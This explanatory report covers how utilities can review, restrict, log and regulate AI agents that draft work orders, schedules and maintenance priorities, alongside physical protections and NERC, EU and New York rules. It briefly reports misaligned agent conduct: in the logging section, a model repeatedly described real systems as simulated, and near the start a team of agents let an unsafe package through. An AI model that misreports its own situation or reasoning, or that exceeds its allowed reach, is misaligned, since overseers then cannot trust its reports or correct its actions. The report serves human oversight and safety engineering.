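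The experiment used only Claude models, and its tasks were software and consulting rather than grid work, but the same kind of failure has happened at utilities. At Columbia Gas, several people each approved part of a package that was unsafe as a whole, and the department that knew about the sensing lines did not have to sign it. A team of agents could do the same if one checks the parts, another checks the dates, and none checks whether the job is safe.

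Copying the safety lead directly would create a new problem, because a lead that can edit every work order, outage request and crew assignment has much greater causal reach than any agent it supervises. A utility could let the lead stop a job but not change it, or give the role to a person. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead that could only stop work, so the utility would have to check whether it still helps.

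### Comparing the remedies

The choice between remedies depends partly on how much time a utility can spend on review. Suppose the approvers in the earlier example spend four minutes on each of the 300 daily recommendations, or 20 staff hours a day, and that a quarter of the errors come from incorrect shared records. The table below assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently and that a second reviewer with separate records catches 80% of the errors the first one misses.

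| Arrangement | Hours of review a day | Wrong recommendations missed a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer checks all 300 | 20 | 438 |
| One reviewer checks only the 60 riskiest | 20 | 575, of which 365 are low-risk |
| Two reviewers check all 300 with the same records | 40 | 307 |
| Two reviewers check all 300 with separate records | 40 | 88 |

A reviewer who checks only the riskiest items has 20 minutes for each. The second row assumes that these 60 items contain two of the day's three errors and that the extra time raises the catch rate for visible errors to 95%. More errors get through in total, because nobody reviews the other 240 items, but the number that get through in the risky items falls from 292 to 210 a year. This is worthwhile only if the unreviewed items really are low-risk, so items should be sorted by fixed criteria, such as which equipment a job affects, and not by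 the agent's estimate of the risk. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement, so the case for it rests mainly on arithmetic.

Adding a second reviewer takes another 20 hours of work a day, and the benefit depends on how independent the two reviewers are. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events the computer did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions. The figure of 307 is therefore probably too optimistic. Giving the second reviewer separate data should help more, particularly when the records are wrong, but someone has to collect that data. For the worn switch, the second reviewer could work from the crew's photographs and the manufacturer's documents, without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

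Planted errors are false recommendations that a utility mixes in with the real ones to see whether reviewers notice. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The main benefit is that the utility learns what share of errors its reviewers actually catch. To measure a catch rate of 80% to within about five percentage points, it needs roughly 250 planted errors, which takes 12 weeks at three a day. The extra reviewing takes only 12 minutes a day, but someone has to write convincing errors, and the software must ensure that a planted one can never reach a crew.

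Planting errors may also keep reviewers more alert. Wolfe and colleagues later found that people missed fewer rare targets when they were given short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback. But reviewers could learn to recognise the planted type of error and still miss other types. Some tests should therefore include a wrong record, which the utility can place in a copy of its database so that nobody uses it for real work.

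Another remedy is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the agent's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The method can therefore protect reviewers from bad advice, but it can also lead them to reject good advice. It takes most of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

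Khuhro reports that CAISO's agent, Genie, finishes its nightly analysis before reviewers start their day, so its opinion is available before they make their decisions. An operator with this routine could withhold the agent's opinion on 15 randomly chosen requests a day until the reviewer has recorded a decision. At ten minutes per request, these reviews would take two and a half hours a day. Comparing the two sets of decisions would show where the agent and the reviewers disagree, and an engineer could then check the equipment to see which was right.

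## Limiting the harm a wrong instruction can do

Some wrong instructions will get past both the software checks and the people who approve an agent's work. A utility can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can change and by installing protective equipment that works the same way whether an agent, a planner or a technician made the mistake.

### Restricting what the agent can change

| Restriction | Route it narrows | Cost in speed | What still gets through |
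| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent writes drafts and a person issues the order | Work orders and switching orders | Someone has to read each draft before a crew receives it | A wrong draft that the reader approves |
| The agent can read certain fields, such as line ratings, but not edit them | Asset records that feed grid software and gates | A genuine correction waits for an engineer | A wrong figure in a note, if an engineer copies it into the field |
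| The software caps the number of changes | Priority lists and crew dispatch | In a storm, changes above the cap wait for staff | A few wrong changes to important equipment |
| Changes take effect after a waiting period | Maintenance and outage schedules | Urgent changes wait too, unless staff can release them early | Mistakes that nobody notices during the wait |
| Staff can undo any change | Priorities, schedules and records | Little, until staff have to trace who used the wrong entry | Whatever crews did before the reversal |

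A draft is harmless only if nothing acts on it. If a scheduler reserves crews based on drafts, a wrong draft can delay other repairs before anyone approves it.

Official advice supports the first two restrictions. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It suggests putting an AI system's recommendations through the site's existing process for approving changes. In its example, a system that predicts maintenance needs can read equipment data but not alter it. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in control systems. Their guidance is about AI on the control side, so a utility would be extending it by applying it to an office agent.

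A badly chosen cap may limit very little. In the earlier example of 200 breakers, each late maintenance job adds 0.015 expected failures a year. With a cap of five deferrals a week, the agent could still defer all 200 jobs in 40 weeks. Allowing no more than ten deferred breakers at once would limit the increase to 10 × 0.015 = 0.15 expected failures a year, compared with 3.0 for all 200. The software can count the agent's changes only if the agent has its own account. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise logging AI systems under a separate identity.

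Longer waiting periods bring diminishing returns. Suppose staff notice half of the remaining mistakes every two days. They would catch 50% of mistakes during a two-day wait, 75% during a four-day wait and 87.5% during a six-day wait, but every correct change would also be delayed for the full period. If nobody checks the pending changes, waiting catches no mistakes. A utility could delay only changes that postpone work and let the agent raise a job's priority immediately. But when crews are fully booked, raising one job's priority pushes another job back, so the software should treat that as a postponement too.

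Undoing a change restores the record but does not reverse the effects the change has already had. If the planner discovers the 20 wrong deferrals after six months and crews catch up immediately, the breakers will still have spent half a year at higher risk, which adds about 20 × 0.015 × 0.5 = 0.15 expected failures. Other people may have copied a wrong entry. If a relay engineer used an incorrect line rating to calculate a setting, correcting the asset record does not change the setting on the relay.

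### Relays, interlocks and reclosing checks

A protective relay trips on excessive current whether the cause is a fallen tree or a bad switching order. This makes it a good defence against mistakes that no one has anticipated, provided its settings are right. Many relays follow a standard curve that trips faster for larger currents:

t = k × 0.14 ÷ [(I ÷ Iₛ)^0.02 − 1]

Here t is the time in seconds, I is the current, Iₛ is the current above which the relay starts timing, and k is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. With k = 0.1 and Iₛ = 400 amperes, the relay trips in 0.3 seconds for a fault of 4,000 amperes. If a wrong record leads the engineer to set Iₛ to 2,000 amperes, the relay takes 1.0 second to trip. The fault then heats the equipment for more than three times as long, and a relay closer to the substation may trip first and cut off more customers. Relay settings should therefore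 be among the fields an agent cannot edit.

An interlock prevents an action until another condition holds. On the worn disconnect switch, it could be a lock whose key comes free only when the circuit breaker is open. A crew with a switching order in the wrong sequence could not then open the disconnect under load. At North Gila in 2011, an interlock that held the disconnect shut until the other switch had closed would have stopped the technician from skipping the step of closing that switch. But an interlock checks only the conditions its designer built into it, so it would not stop a crew from taking the intended line out of service on the wrong evening.

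Another device checks whether it is safe to close a breaker between two live parts of the grid. The alternating voltages on the two sides have to be nearly in step. If both have magnitude V and they are out of step by an angle δ, the voltage across the open breaker is

2V × sin(δ ÷ 2)

When the voltages on the two sides of an open breaker are equal in size but 10 degrees out of step, the difference between them is 17% of the voltage on either side. At 60 degrees the difference equals that voltage, and closing the breaker could send a damaging surge through the lines and nearby generators. A synchronism-check relay measures the difference and blocks the command to close if it is too large. An agent's overconfident estimate of the restoration time cannot change that measurement. The relay does not bring the voltages back into step, however, so operators may have to change power plants' output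 before they can reconnect the line.

### Lockout, testing and grounding

Crews have their own protection against a wrong document. Before they replace the worn switch, they lock and tag the devices that could make it live. These locks stay in place even if an agent marks the job as finished too early.

A remote "off" command is not enough to make a circuit safe to work on. Southern Utah University's *Working On or Near Energized Circuits*, a set of general workplace rules, forbids relying only on push buttons or interlocks to de-energize a circuit, or using interlocks in place of lockout. It also requires a qualified person to test that no source is still supplying voltage.

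The crew then connects the conductors to ground. If someone energizes the line by mistake, the grounds carry most of the current away from the workers and cause a relay to trip. They also protect against a source that was off during the test, such as a customer's generator that starts an hour later.

According to the *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool* from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, crews may treat a line as de-energized only if they have met every requirement of the de-energizing rule. Otherwise they must work as though it were live, using the tools and distances required for live work, so a missing step should slow the job down rather than put the crew at risk.

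These protections depend on people having time to carry them out. If a scheduling agent allows 20 minutes for a lockout that takes 40, the crew must either run late or skip steps. A utility can avoid this by giving each type of job a minimum duration that the agent cannot shorten.

### Gas regulators at each customer's meter

The changes made after the Merrimack Valley gas disaster are a clear example of local protection. In the old low-pressure system, one error at a regulator station could affect every customer, and the company had to shut off gas to 10,894 of them.

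The system that replaced it carries gas at a higher pressure, with a regulator at each meter to reduce it. According to the NTSB, each regulator includes a device that protects the customer's pipes and appliances if the regulator fails. A common type is a relief valve, which opens at a set pressure and vents gas outdoors. Large electrical transformers have similar pressure-relief devices for faults inside the tank. The gas company also fits an excess flow valve on the pipe to each building, which restricts the flow if that pipe breaks.

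If another station error sent too much pressure into the mains and one meter in 1,000 failed to hold it back, about 11 homes would be in danger instead of 10,894. The failure rate is made up, but the NTSB considers it highly unlikely that excess pressure in such a main would affect multiple customers.

The meter regulator reacts to pressure, so it can protect against mistakes its designers never considered. Earlier accidents in low-pressure systems had different causes. In Gary, Indiana, in 1969, an employee opened a valve by mistake. In Mansfield, Ohio, in 1978, a crew connected a high-pressure main to a low-pressure one that they had misidentified. Water flooded a regulator vault in East Boston in 1983, and mistakes during maintenance on a Chicago regulator in 1992 led to explosions and fires that killed four people. A device at each meter could have limited the damage in all four cases.

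A backup at the station is less independent. In January 2018, eight months before the Merrimack Valley disaster, debris in both regulators at another NiSource station raised the pressure in Longmeadow, Massachusetts. The Winthrop Avenue station, where the Merrimack Valley accident began, met the federal rules for backup protection and still failed. When the NTSB reported in 2019, those rules required protection at each customer's connection for high-pressure systems but not for low-pressure ones.

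Protection at each meter is vulnerable to an error repeated at every meter. If an agent that orders parts chose the wrong regulator for all 10,894 customers, one mistake could again affect thousands of homes. Buying and testing the regulators in small batches would reduce that risk.

### Starting from the outcome that must not happen

No utility can afford to add physical protection everywhere. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), part of the US Department of Energy, has developed two related methods for choosing where to add it. INL designed both to counter cyberattacks, but many of the physical changes that result from using them also protect against mistakes.

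Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) assumes that a skilled attacker will get into the network. Oberhaus (2025) sets out the method's four steps in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, an article for the laboratory. The table applies them to the earlier example of a dispatch agent and a pumping station that serves a town whose tank holds three and a half hours of water.

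| Step in CCE | What the team does | The pumping station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consequence prioritization | Chooses the functions that must not fail | The town must not run out of water |
| System of systems analysis | Maps what those functions depend on | The pumps need power, and repairs depend on the dispatch queue |
| Consequence-based targeting | Works out how an attacker could cause the failure | Here, how a wrong repair priority could leave the station without power for four hours |
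| Mitigations and protections | Removes or breaks that path | A larger tank, or a generator on site that starts by itself |

A tank that holds six hours of water would protect the town against a dispatcher's mistake as well as an agent's. The town would still run out of water if a repair took eight hours, so the team has to decide how long an outage to design for.

Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) is a broader approach that engineers can use from the first stage of a design. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the US government called for putting the Department of Energy's national CIE strategy into practice. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide*, which is meant to complement cybersecurity standards, gives engineers questions to ask at each stage of a system's life rather than a fixed procedure.

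Wright, Bochman and Ohrt (2023), in *A National Secure-by-Design Strategy*, illustrate the approach with a water utility that wants to control its pumps through a cloud service. The design team decides that the worst outcome would be someone starting and stopping the pumps so quickly that they break. It adds a $50 analogue time-delay relay to the pump controller. The relay prevents rapid restarts whatever command arrives, and because it is analogue, nobody can change its delay over the network. The relay would not help if someone left the pumps off all day, so the utility would need another safeguard for that.

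INL's later *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) describes a more detailed procedure for both new and existing equipment. Engineers define what a system is for, list the data it uses and the order in which it acts, ask what harm false data or commands could do at each step, and then choose protections. One example is a large battery whose management system disconnects a module when its temperature exceeds a stored limit. Listing the data shows that this protection depends on a number someone entered. If the number came from an asset record that an agent had got wrong, the module could stay connected when dangerously hot. A separate thermal switch with a fixed limit would still disconnect it.

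### What the published applications found

INL first tested CCE with the utility Florida Power and Light. Oberhaus calls the trial a success and reports that it fundamentally changed how the company ran its digital systems, but gives no measurements. In a later study of a major gas company, the team asked how an attacker could disrupt enough of the gas supply to affect power plants. It narrowed the problem from thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. That helps a company decide where to spend money, but it does not show how much safer the pipeline became.

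By July 2025, INL had run more than 35 training and security projects with large utilities and defence sites, and the programme had received over $40 million in federal money since 2018. Idaho now gives water projects a better chance of a state grant if they include CIE. Menser (2025) reports in *Securing water systems against cyber-threats* that 45% of respondents to the state's call said they would include it. These figures measure interest in the methods rather than accidents prevented. INL's training material includes a substation case in the *CIE Workbook Workshop*, but the project is fictional.

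*Electric power system security* (2025), which simulated attacks on a 24-bus network, offers some evidence on how to divide effort between digital and physical protection. When new firewall rules could stop the attacker, the best plan used them at 22 of the 24 buses, which prevented any effect on the grid and added 0.29% to planning-stage cost. When the attacker could get past the firewalls, the best plan relied somewhat less on them and more on power plants' output and reserve capacity. The same reasoning probably applies to an AI agent whose mistakes get through software checks, but the study did not test such an agent.

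### Where physical protection falls short

Protective devices usually guard one piece of equipment, and the grid can fail even if they all work. The relays that disconnected the APS line in 2011 worked correctly, but more relays would not have given the rest of the grid the spare capacity it lacked.

Old equipment is another obstacle. If a utility replaces its switches every 40 years and adds interlocks only to new ones, it will take 20 years to protect half of them. Menser reports that water utilities, too, usually refurbish parts of old systems rather than build new ones. Andrew Ohrt, a consultant whose firm licenses INL's method, told Menser that 80% of the necessary changes are relatively straightforward. Those would include the $50 relay but not replacing a town's gas mains.

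Modernisation can also remove the option of running equipment by hand. When attackers shut down a water system in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, staff kept the water flowing by operating the system manually. Menser notes that the older analogue equipment in many water systems makes manual operation easier. A utility that replaces such equipment should check that its staff can still operate the new system by hand.

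Slow damage may not trigger any device until it is too late. In 2010, an oil pipeline in Marshall, Michigan, split along cracks that had grown from corrosion and other defects. The NTSB found that the company kept pumping for 17 hours because its staff did not realise the pipe had burst, and that more than 840,000 gallons of oil escaped. Similarly, an agent that postpones a breaker's maintenance does not cause a relay to trip.

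Neglected maintenance can weaken the protection itself. Suppose a protective device develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year, and crews test it every T years and repair any fault they find. The chance that it fails when needed is then about

λ × T ÷ 2

Suppose a protective device develops hidden faults at a rate λ of 0.01 per year. If crews test it every two years, the average chance that it will fail when needed is 1%. If an agent stretches the interval to six years, that chance rises to 3%. For two independent devices that crews test at the same time, the chance that both fail is about (λ × T)² ÷ 3, where T is the test interval in years. The same change therefore raises that chance ninefold, from roughly 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 830. The longest permitted test interval for each protective device should be one of the fields that the agent cannot edit.

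## Meeting the rules and keeping a record

A utility can choose to stop an agent from editing a relay's test interval. Whether a regulator can require this depends on what each rule covers, and regulators wrote most existing rules for computers that act directly on equipment.

### The 15-minute test in US reliability standards

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the mandatory cybersecurity rules for the North American high-voltage grid, which NERC calls the bulk electric system (BES). Most local distribution lines are outside them. Each company first has to work out which of its computers are "BES Cyber Assets". NARUC's *Core Sector*, a glossary from the association of US state utility regulators, reproduces the definition. A device is covered if both of these are true:

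- If it failed, worked badly or were misused, it would harm some facility, system or equipment within 15 minutes of the moment it was needed or went wrong.
- The loss of that facility, system or equipment when needed would affect the reliable operation of the bulk electric system.

Spare equipment does not exempt a computer from the rules. For example, a computer that can disconnect one of two parallel lines is covered even if the other line could carry all the power.

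FERC approved the 15-minute wording in a rule published in the Federal Register (2013). NERC's *Cyber Security — BES Cyber System Categorization* (2022), a draft revision of the standard, explains that NERC wanted to cover systems that matter to real-time operations and chose 15 minutes because "real time" was too vague. The table applies the test to three agents.

| What the agent does | Likely time from mistake to effect | Is it covered? |
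| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks breakers for yearly maintenance | Months or years | No |
| Drafts tomorrow's switching order | Most of a day | Probably not, unless it can still edit the order during the switching |
| Advises control-room operators live | Minutes | Probably, if operators act on its advice |

The maintenance agent is the easiest to classify, because even deferring maintenance on all 200 breakers in the earlier example would harm nothing within 15 minutes. The CIP standard on information protection may also apply if the agent reads files that would help an attacker get into the control systems. But that standard is about keeping information secret, so it doesn't address the risk that the agent sets the wrong maintenance priorities.

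For the switching agent, the answer depends on how late it can change the order. If it finishes a draft at noon and the crew opens the first switch at 8 a.m. the next day, staff have 20 hours to find a mistake. If the agent can still change the order at 8:05, a wrong edit could affect a switch at 8:10. A utility can keep the agent on the safe side of the test by locking the order once a person approves it.

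The live adviser is harder to classify because the definition does not mention people. A utility could argue that the operator causes the effect and the agent only gives an opinion. An auditor could reply that NERC's 2022 draft includes systems that "perform or support" reliability tasks, and that an operator with five minutes to act may have no time to check the advice.

The auditor could also cite NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2024), written for a new definition of "control center". It treats facilities as part of the control centre if they contain computers that operators require to monitor and control the grid in real time. An agent whose advice operators can ignore might not qualify at first. If operators later stop monitoring the grid themselves because the agent does it, they require the agent, and its classification could change even if its software doesn't. A utility should therefore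 repeat the test when working habits change. The 2022 draft requires a review at least every 15 months, which may not be often enough to catch such changes promptly.

If the rules covered the agent, the utility would have to meet requirements for access, training, change management, incident reporting and recovery. These would make it harder to tamper with the agent, but they would not require its advice to be correct.

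Some of NERC's other standards come closer to that because they regulate the condition of the grid, regardless of who or what made the decision. Its vegetation standard, FAC-003, requires owners of major transmission lines to keep trees a minimum distance away, and PRC-005 sets maximum intervals for maintaining protection systems. If an agent postpones tree trimming for too long, the company has broken the rule, just as it would have if a clerk had postponed it. The weakness of such rules is that an inspector may not discover the breach until the trees have already grown too close to the line.

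### What US regulators changed in 2026

In March 2026 FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards and 18 revised definitions, including the one for BES Cyber Assets. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that the changes are meant to let companies run several virtual computers on shared hardware. NERC's 2022 draft kept the 15-minute limit, and nothing in FERC's reasons for approving the definitions suggests that the limit changed. One supplier asked FERC to address cloud services, but FERC replied that the subject was outside the proceeding's scope. The order therefore leaves open how a company should handle a covered agent that runs on a supplier's cloud, as many agents do.

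The older versions remain mandatory for now, although from late November 2026 companies could adopt the new ones early by notifying the regional bodies that help NERC enforce its standards. The Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), from a law firm, gives 1 April 2028 as the date the new versions become mandatory. However, the formula it gives, the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, would make the date 1 July 2028, so companies should confirm it with NERC.

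FERC and NERC also acted on AI in 2026, but as a source of electricity demand. In July, FERC ordered mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). In November, NERC and PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, sent FERC separate proposals for these loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). A data centre that suddenly disconnects can disturb the grid within seconds, which is a different problem from an agent misjudging a work order.

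### The principles of December 2025

The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published on 3 December 2025 has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and manage the data and suppliers it depends on.
3. Set up governance, testing and clear responsibility for AI.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

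The agencies say people remain responsible for physical safety. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also want staff to keep the skills to work without AI and to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear.

They recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing connection into that network. As a fail-safe, they advise companies to set performance limits below which the process returns to conventional automation or manual work, and to plan how staff would bypass or replace the AI.

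The guidance only partly covers business-side agents. Its stated scope is AI in control-system environments, but its table of uses places language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, the business levels, and mentions agents that improve workflows between business and engineering. The ticket agent fits that description. However, the data-flow advice would not limit the agent's influence on equipment, because its mistakes reach the equipment through work orders, not through a connection into the control network.

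The agencies' worked example has the same gap. It describes a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures, and the only risk it lists is that a company might waste money by replacing equipment too early. It leaves out the risk that the system could miss a generator that is about to fail, which could damage equipment or interrupt supply.

All of this advice is voluntary, as is the zero-trust guide of April 2026. A utility can still apply the advice to its office agents, and the fail-safe part suits them well. For example, if the ticket agent wrongly defers more than 2% of a monthly sample, the planner could return to ranking by hand until someone finds the cause.

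### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The "high-risk" category in the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

Read literally, the second part could include an agent that drafts work orders, since leaving a grounding step out of one could kill a worker. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

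On that reading, an agent that drafts orders to save planners time is probably outside the category, while an agent sold to check orders for missing lockout steps is closer to being inside it. This is odd, because the drafting agent can introduce the dangerous mistakes that the checking agent is meant to catch. Because the intended purpose matters, a utility should read how the supplier describes the product, and should not quietly start using a drafting tool as a safety check.

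The Act also exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. A supplier that relies on this exemption has to document its reasons. An agent that puts an order into the standard format might qualify. The case for exemption is much weaker if the agent chooses the isolation points and the planner usually accepts them.

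The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. An example close to a work-order agent would be a better guide than the recital.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must keep automatic logs and allow effective human oversight, and the people overseeing them must be aware of automation bias. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. The high-risk duties for electricity supply were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A utility should take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act, because summaries written before the proposal give only the earlier date.

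### New York's inquiry

New York's definition of AI is broad enough to include every agent discussed so far. According to Utility Dive, the state Public Service Commission's order includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". The definition applies regardless of how quickly the effect occurs or which network the system is on. The commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days from 17 September 2026 to file inventories of their AI systems. A utility would have to list the ticket agent, and probably its load-forecasting software too.

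The utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures for AI, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The commission named risks including hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", where a system works well until conditions change. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities will have to report twice a year, under a requirement that is one of the first of its kind in the country.

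The order opens an inquiry and does not restrict what an agent may do. The commission will learn little from a list of uses about how agents can affect grid equipment unless utilities say who acts on each output. For example, "AI ranks maintenance tickets" could describe an agent whose rankings a planner rewrites every week or one whose rankings go straight into the schedule.

### What a usable record contains

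A utility that discovers a wrong recommendation needs to find out what caused it and which other decisions have the same fault. The expert Wilden quoted in October 2026 said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. That is one person's judgement, but any utility can check whether this is true of its own records by choosing ten old recommendations and trying to trace each one from the data to the equipment.

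The table shows what a record could contain for the worn switch. It uses the earlier example of a town with three supply lines, where one line can be out of service only while demand is below 100 megawatts.

| What to record | Example | What it helps investigators find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Demand forecast of 90 megawatts at 1 a.m. and line ratings of 100 megawatts | What the agent had read |
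| Source and date of each input | Forecast from the planning software at 6 p.m.; ratings from the asset record, last checked in 2019 | Whether the data were old or came from a field the agent could edit |
| Recommendation | Start at 1 a.m.; the agent rejected 10 p.m. and could not find the relay drawing | What the agent proposed, rejected and failed to find |
| Approver | The outage engineer's name, the time, and the separate grid study the engineer used | Whether someone made an independent check |
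| Action taken | Operator opened the breaker at 1:07 a.m. | Whether staff followed the recommendation |
| Result | Demand peaked at 94 megawatts; line back in service at 4:40 a.m. | Whether the forecast and the plan were right |

The record should hold a copy of each value, not just a link to it. If someone corrects a line rating in March, a link in February's record will show the corrected figure, and the February recommendation will look like a reasoning error when the cause was bad data.

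Good records also help a utility limit the damage from an error more quickly. Suppose an agent makes 300 recommendations a day, and after six months the utility learns that one line's rating was wrong. Without a record of inputs, staff would have to recheck about 54,750 recommendations. At four minutes each, that would take 3,650 hours. If the records show that only 110 recommendations used that rating, the work takes about seven hours.

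The "why" in the expert's remark is the hardest part to recover. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence, as Anthropic found when a model repeatedly described real systems as simulated. It is better to rerun the agent with one input changed. Language models usually have some built-in randomness, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note, so one repeat proves little, and an investigator would need to compare many runs. If the agent recommends the unsafe outage in 18 of 20 runs with the wrong rating but in only 1 of 20 with the right one, the rating is very probably the cause. To make these reruns possible, the utility has to save the agent's instructions and settings, and its contract should guarantee access to the old version of the model.

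The record also has to include what the agent dismissed. An article in Utility Dive gives the example of a security tool that flags 10,000 events a day and an AI system that selects 500 of them for staff. An auditor may ask why the system dismissed the other 9,500, and according to the article, most utilities today could not explain. The same question arises when an agent screens hundreds of outage requests and flags a few.

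Software outside the agent should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it. The work order number can link the office entries to the control room's log, so nobody has to match them by time and place. Typing a one-minute note on each of 300 daily recommendations would take approvers five hours, so the software should record everything it can and require a note only when an approver changes or refuses a recommendation.

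How long to keep a record depends on how slowly the harm could appear. The EU's minimum for logs from high-risk systems is six months, and NERC's 2022 draft requires three calendar years for compliance evidence. Either would be enough for a switching order, but if a breaker's maintenance was deferred, crews might not discover the damage until an inspection six years later. A simple rule is to keep the record until someone next inspects the equipment, and to keep the source of a rating or relay setting for as long as that rating or setting is in use.

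Such a log would be valuable to an attacker because it would collect network diagrams, relay settings and outage plans in one place. CISA and ASD's ACSC rank this engineering data among the information that most needs protection. The utility should restrict who can read the log as carefully as it restricts access to the systems the log describes.

### Whether regulators should widen the rules

The best argument for wider rules is that a utility does not bear all the harm its agent could cause. In 2006, a change to one German company's outage schedule contributed to power cuts across western Europe. If most of the damage from a bad schedule would fall on other companies' customers, a utility has too little reason to pay for careful checks.

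Small effects can also add up. In March 2026, on the same day it approved the virtualization standards, FERC approved stronger protections for "low impact" systems, including intrusion detection and password safeguards for remote users. FERC was concerned that a coordinated attack on many such systems could disrupt the grid. An agent that makes the same mistake about 200 breakers raises a similar concern, even without an attacker.

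Part of the argument against a detailed rule for today's agents is the time it could take. NERC began the formal process of revising the CIP standards for virtualization in 2016, held ballots in 2021 and 2022, and asked FERC for approval in 2024. FERC approved the revised standards in 2026, and they become mandatory in 2028, 12 years after the process began. At that pace, utilities would have replaced today's agents long before the rule took effect.

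Approval procedures also have drawbacks. Under the current CIP process, a company whose equipment cannot meet a requirement must apply for an exception. Industry groups told FERC that companies had to seek approval again even to add a door-control panel of a type that already had an exception. A similar rule for agents could make the grid less safe. If a regulator took 60 days to approve each new version, staff would have to either keep using an agent with a known fault for two months after the supplier had fixed it or do without the agent. Small utilities would find the paperwork hardest. There is no public record of an agent in a utility's business systems causing an accident, so regulators would be guessing which requirements prevent harm.

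Extending the 15-minute limit would be a poor solution. A 24-hour limit would cover many switching drafts but not maintenance rankings, and a one-year limit would cover the rankings but also much of the utility's ordinary office software, including its payroll and spare-parts purchasing systems. A rule based on the type of output would be more precise. It could apply to any agent that sets or recommends equipment ratings, outage times, switching steps or the maintenance of protective devices.

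Such a rule could follow the compromise FERC reached on exceptions in March 2026. NERC had proposed letting companies decide for themselves when a system could not meet a requirement, without having to report it. FERC agreed that companies need not ask for approval, but it directed NERC to write clear criteria, collect a report on each exception and send FERC a yearly summary that does not disclose any company's details. A similar rule for agents would let a utility start using one without waiting for approval, as long as the utility reported what the agent's outputs affect and kept good enough records to reconstruct the agent's decisions. FERC also said it would reconsider how often it needs the summaries after receiving three of them, and a rule for agents could include a similar review.
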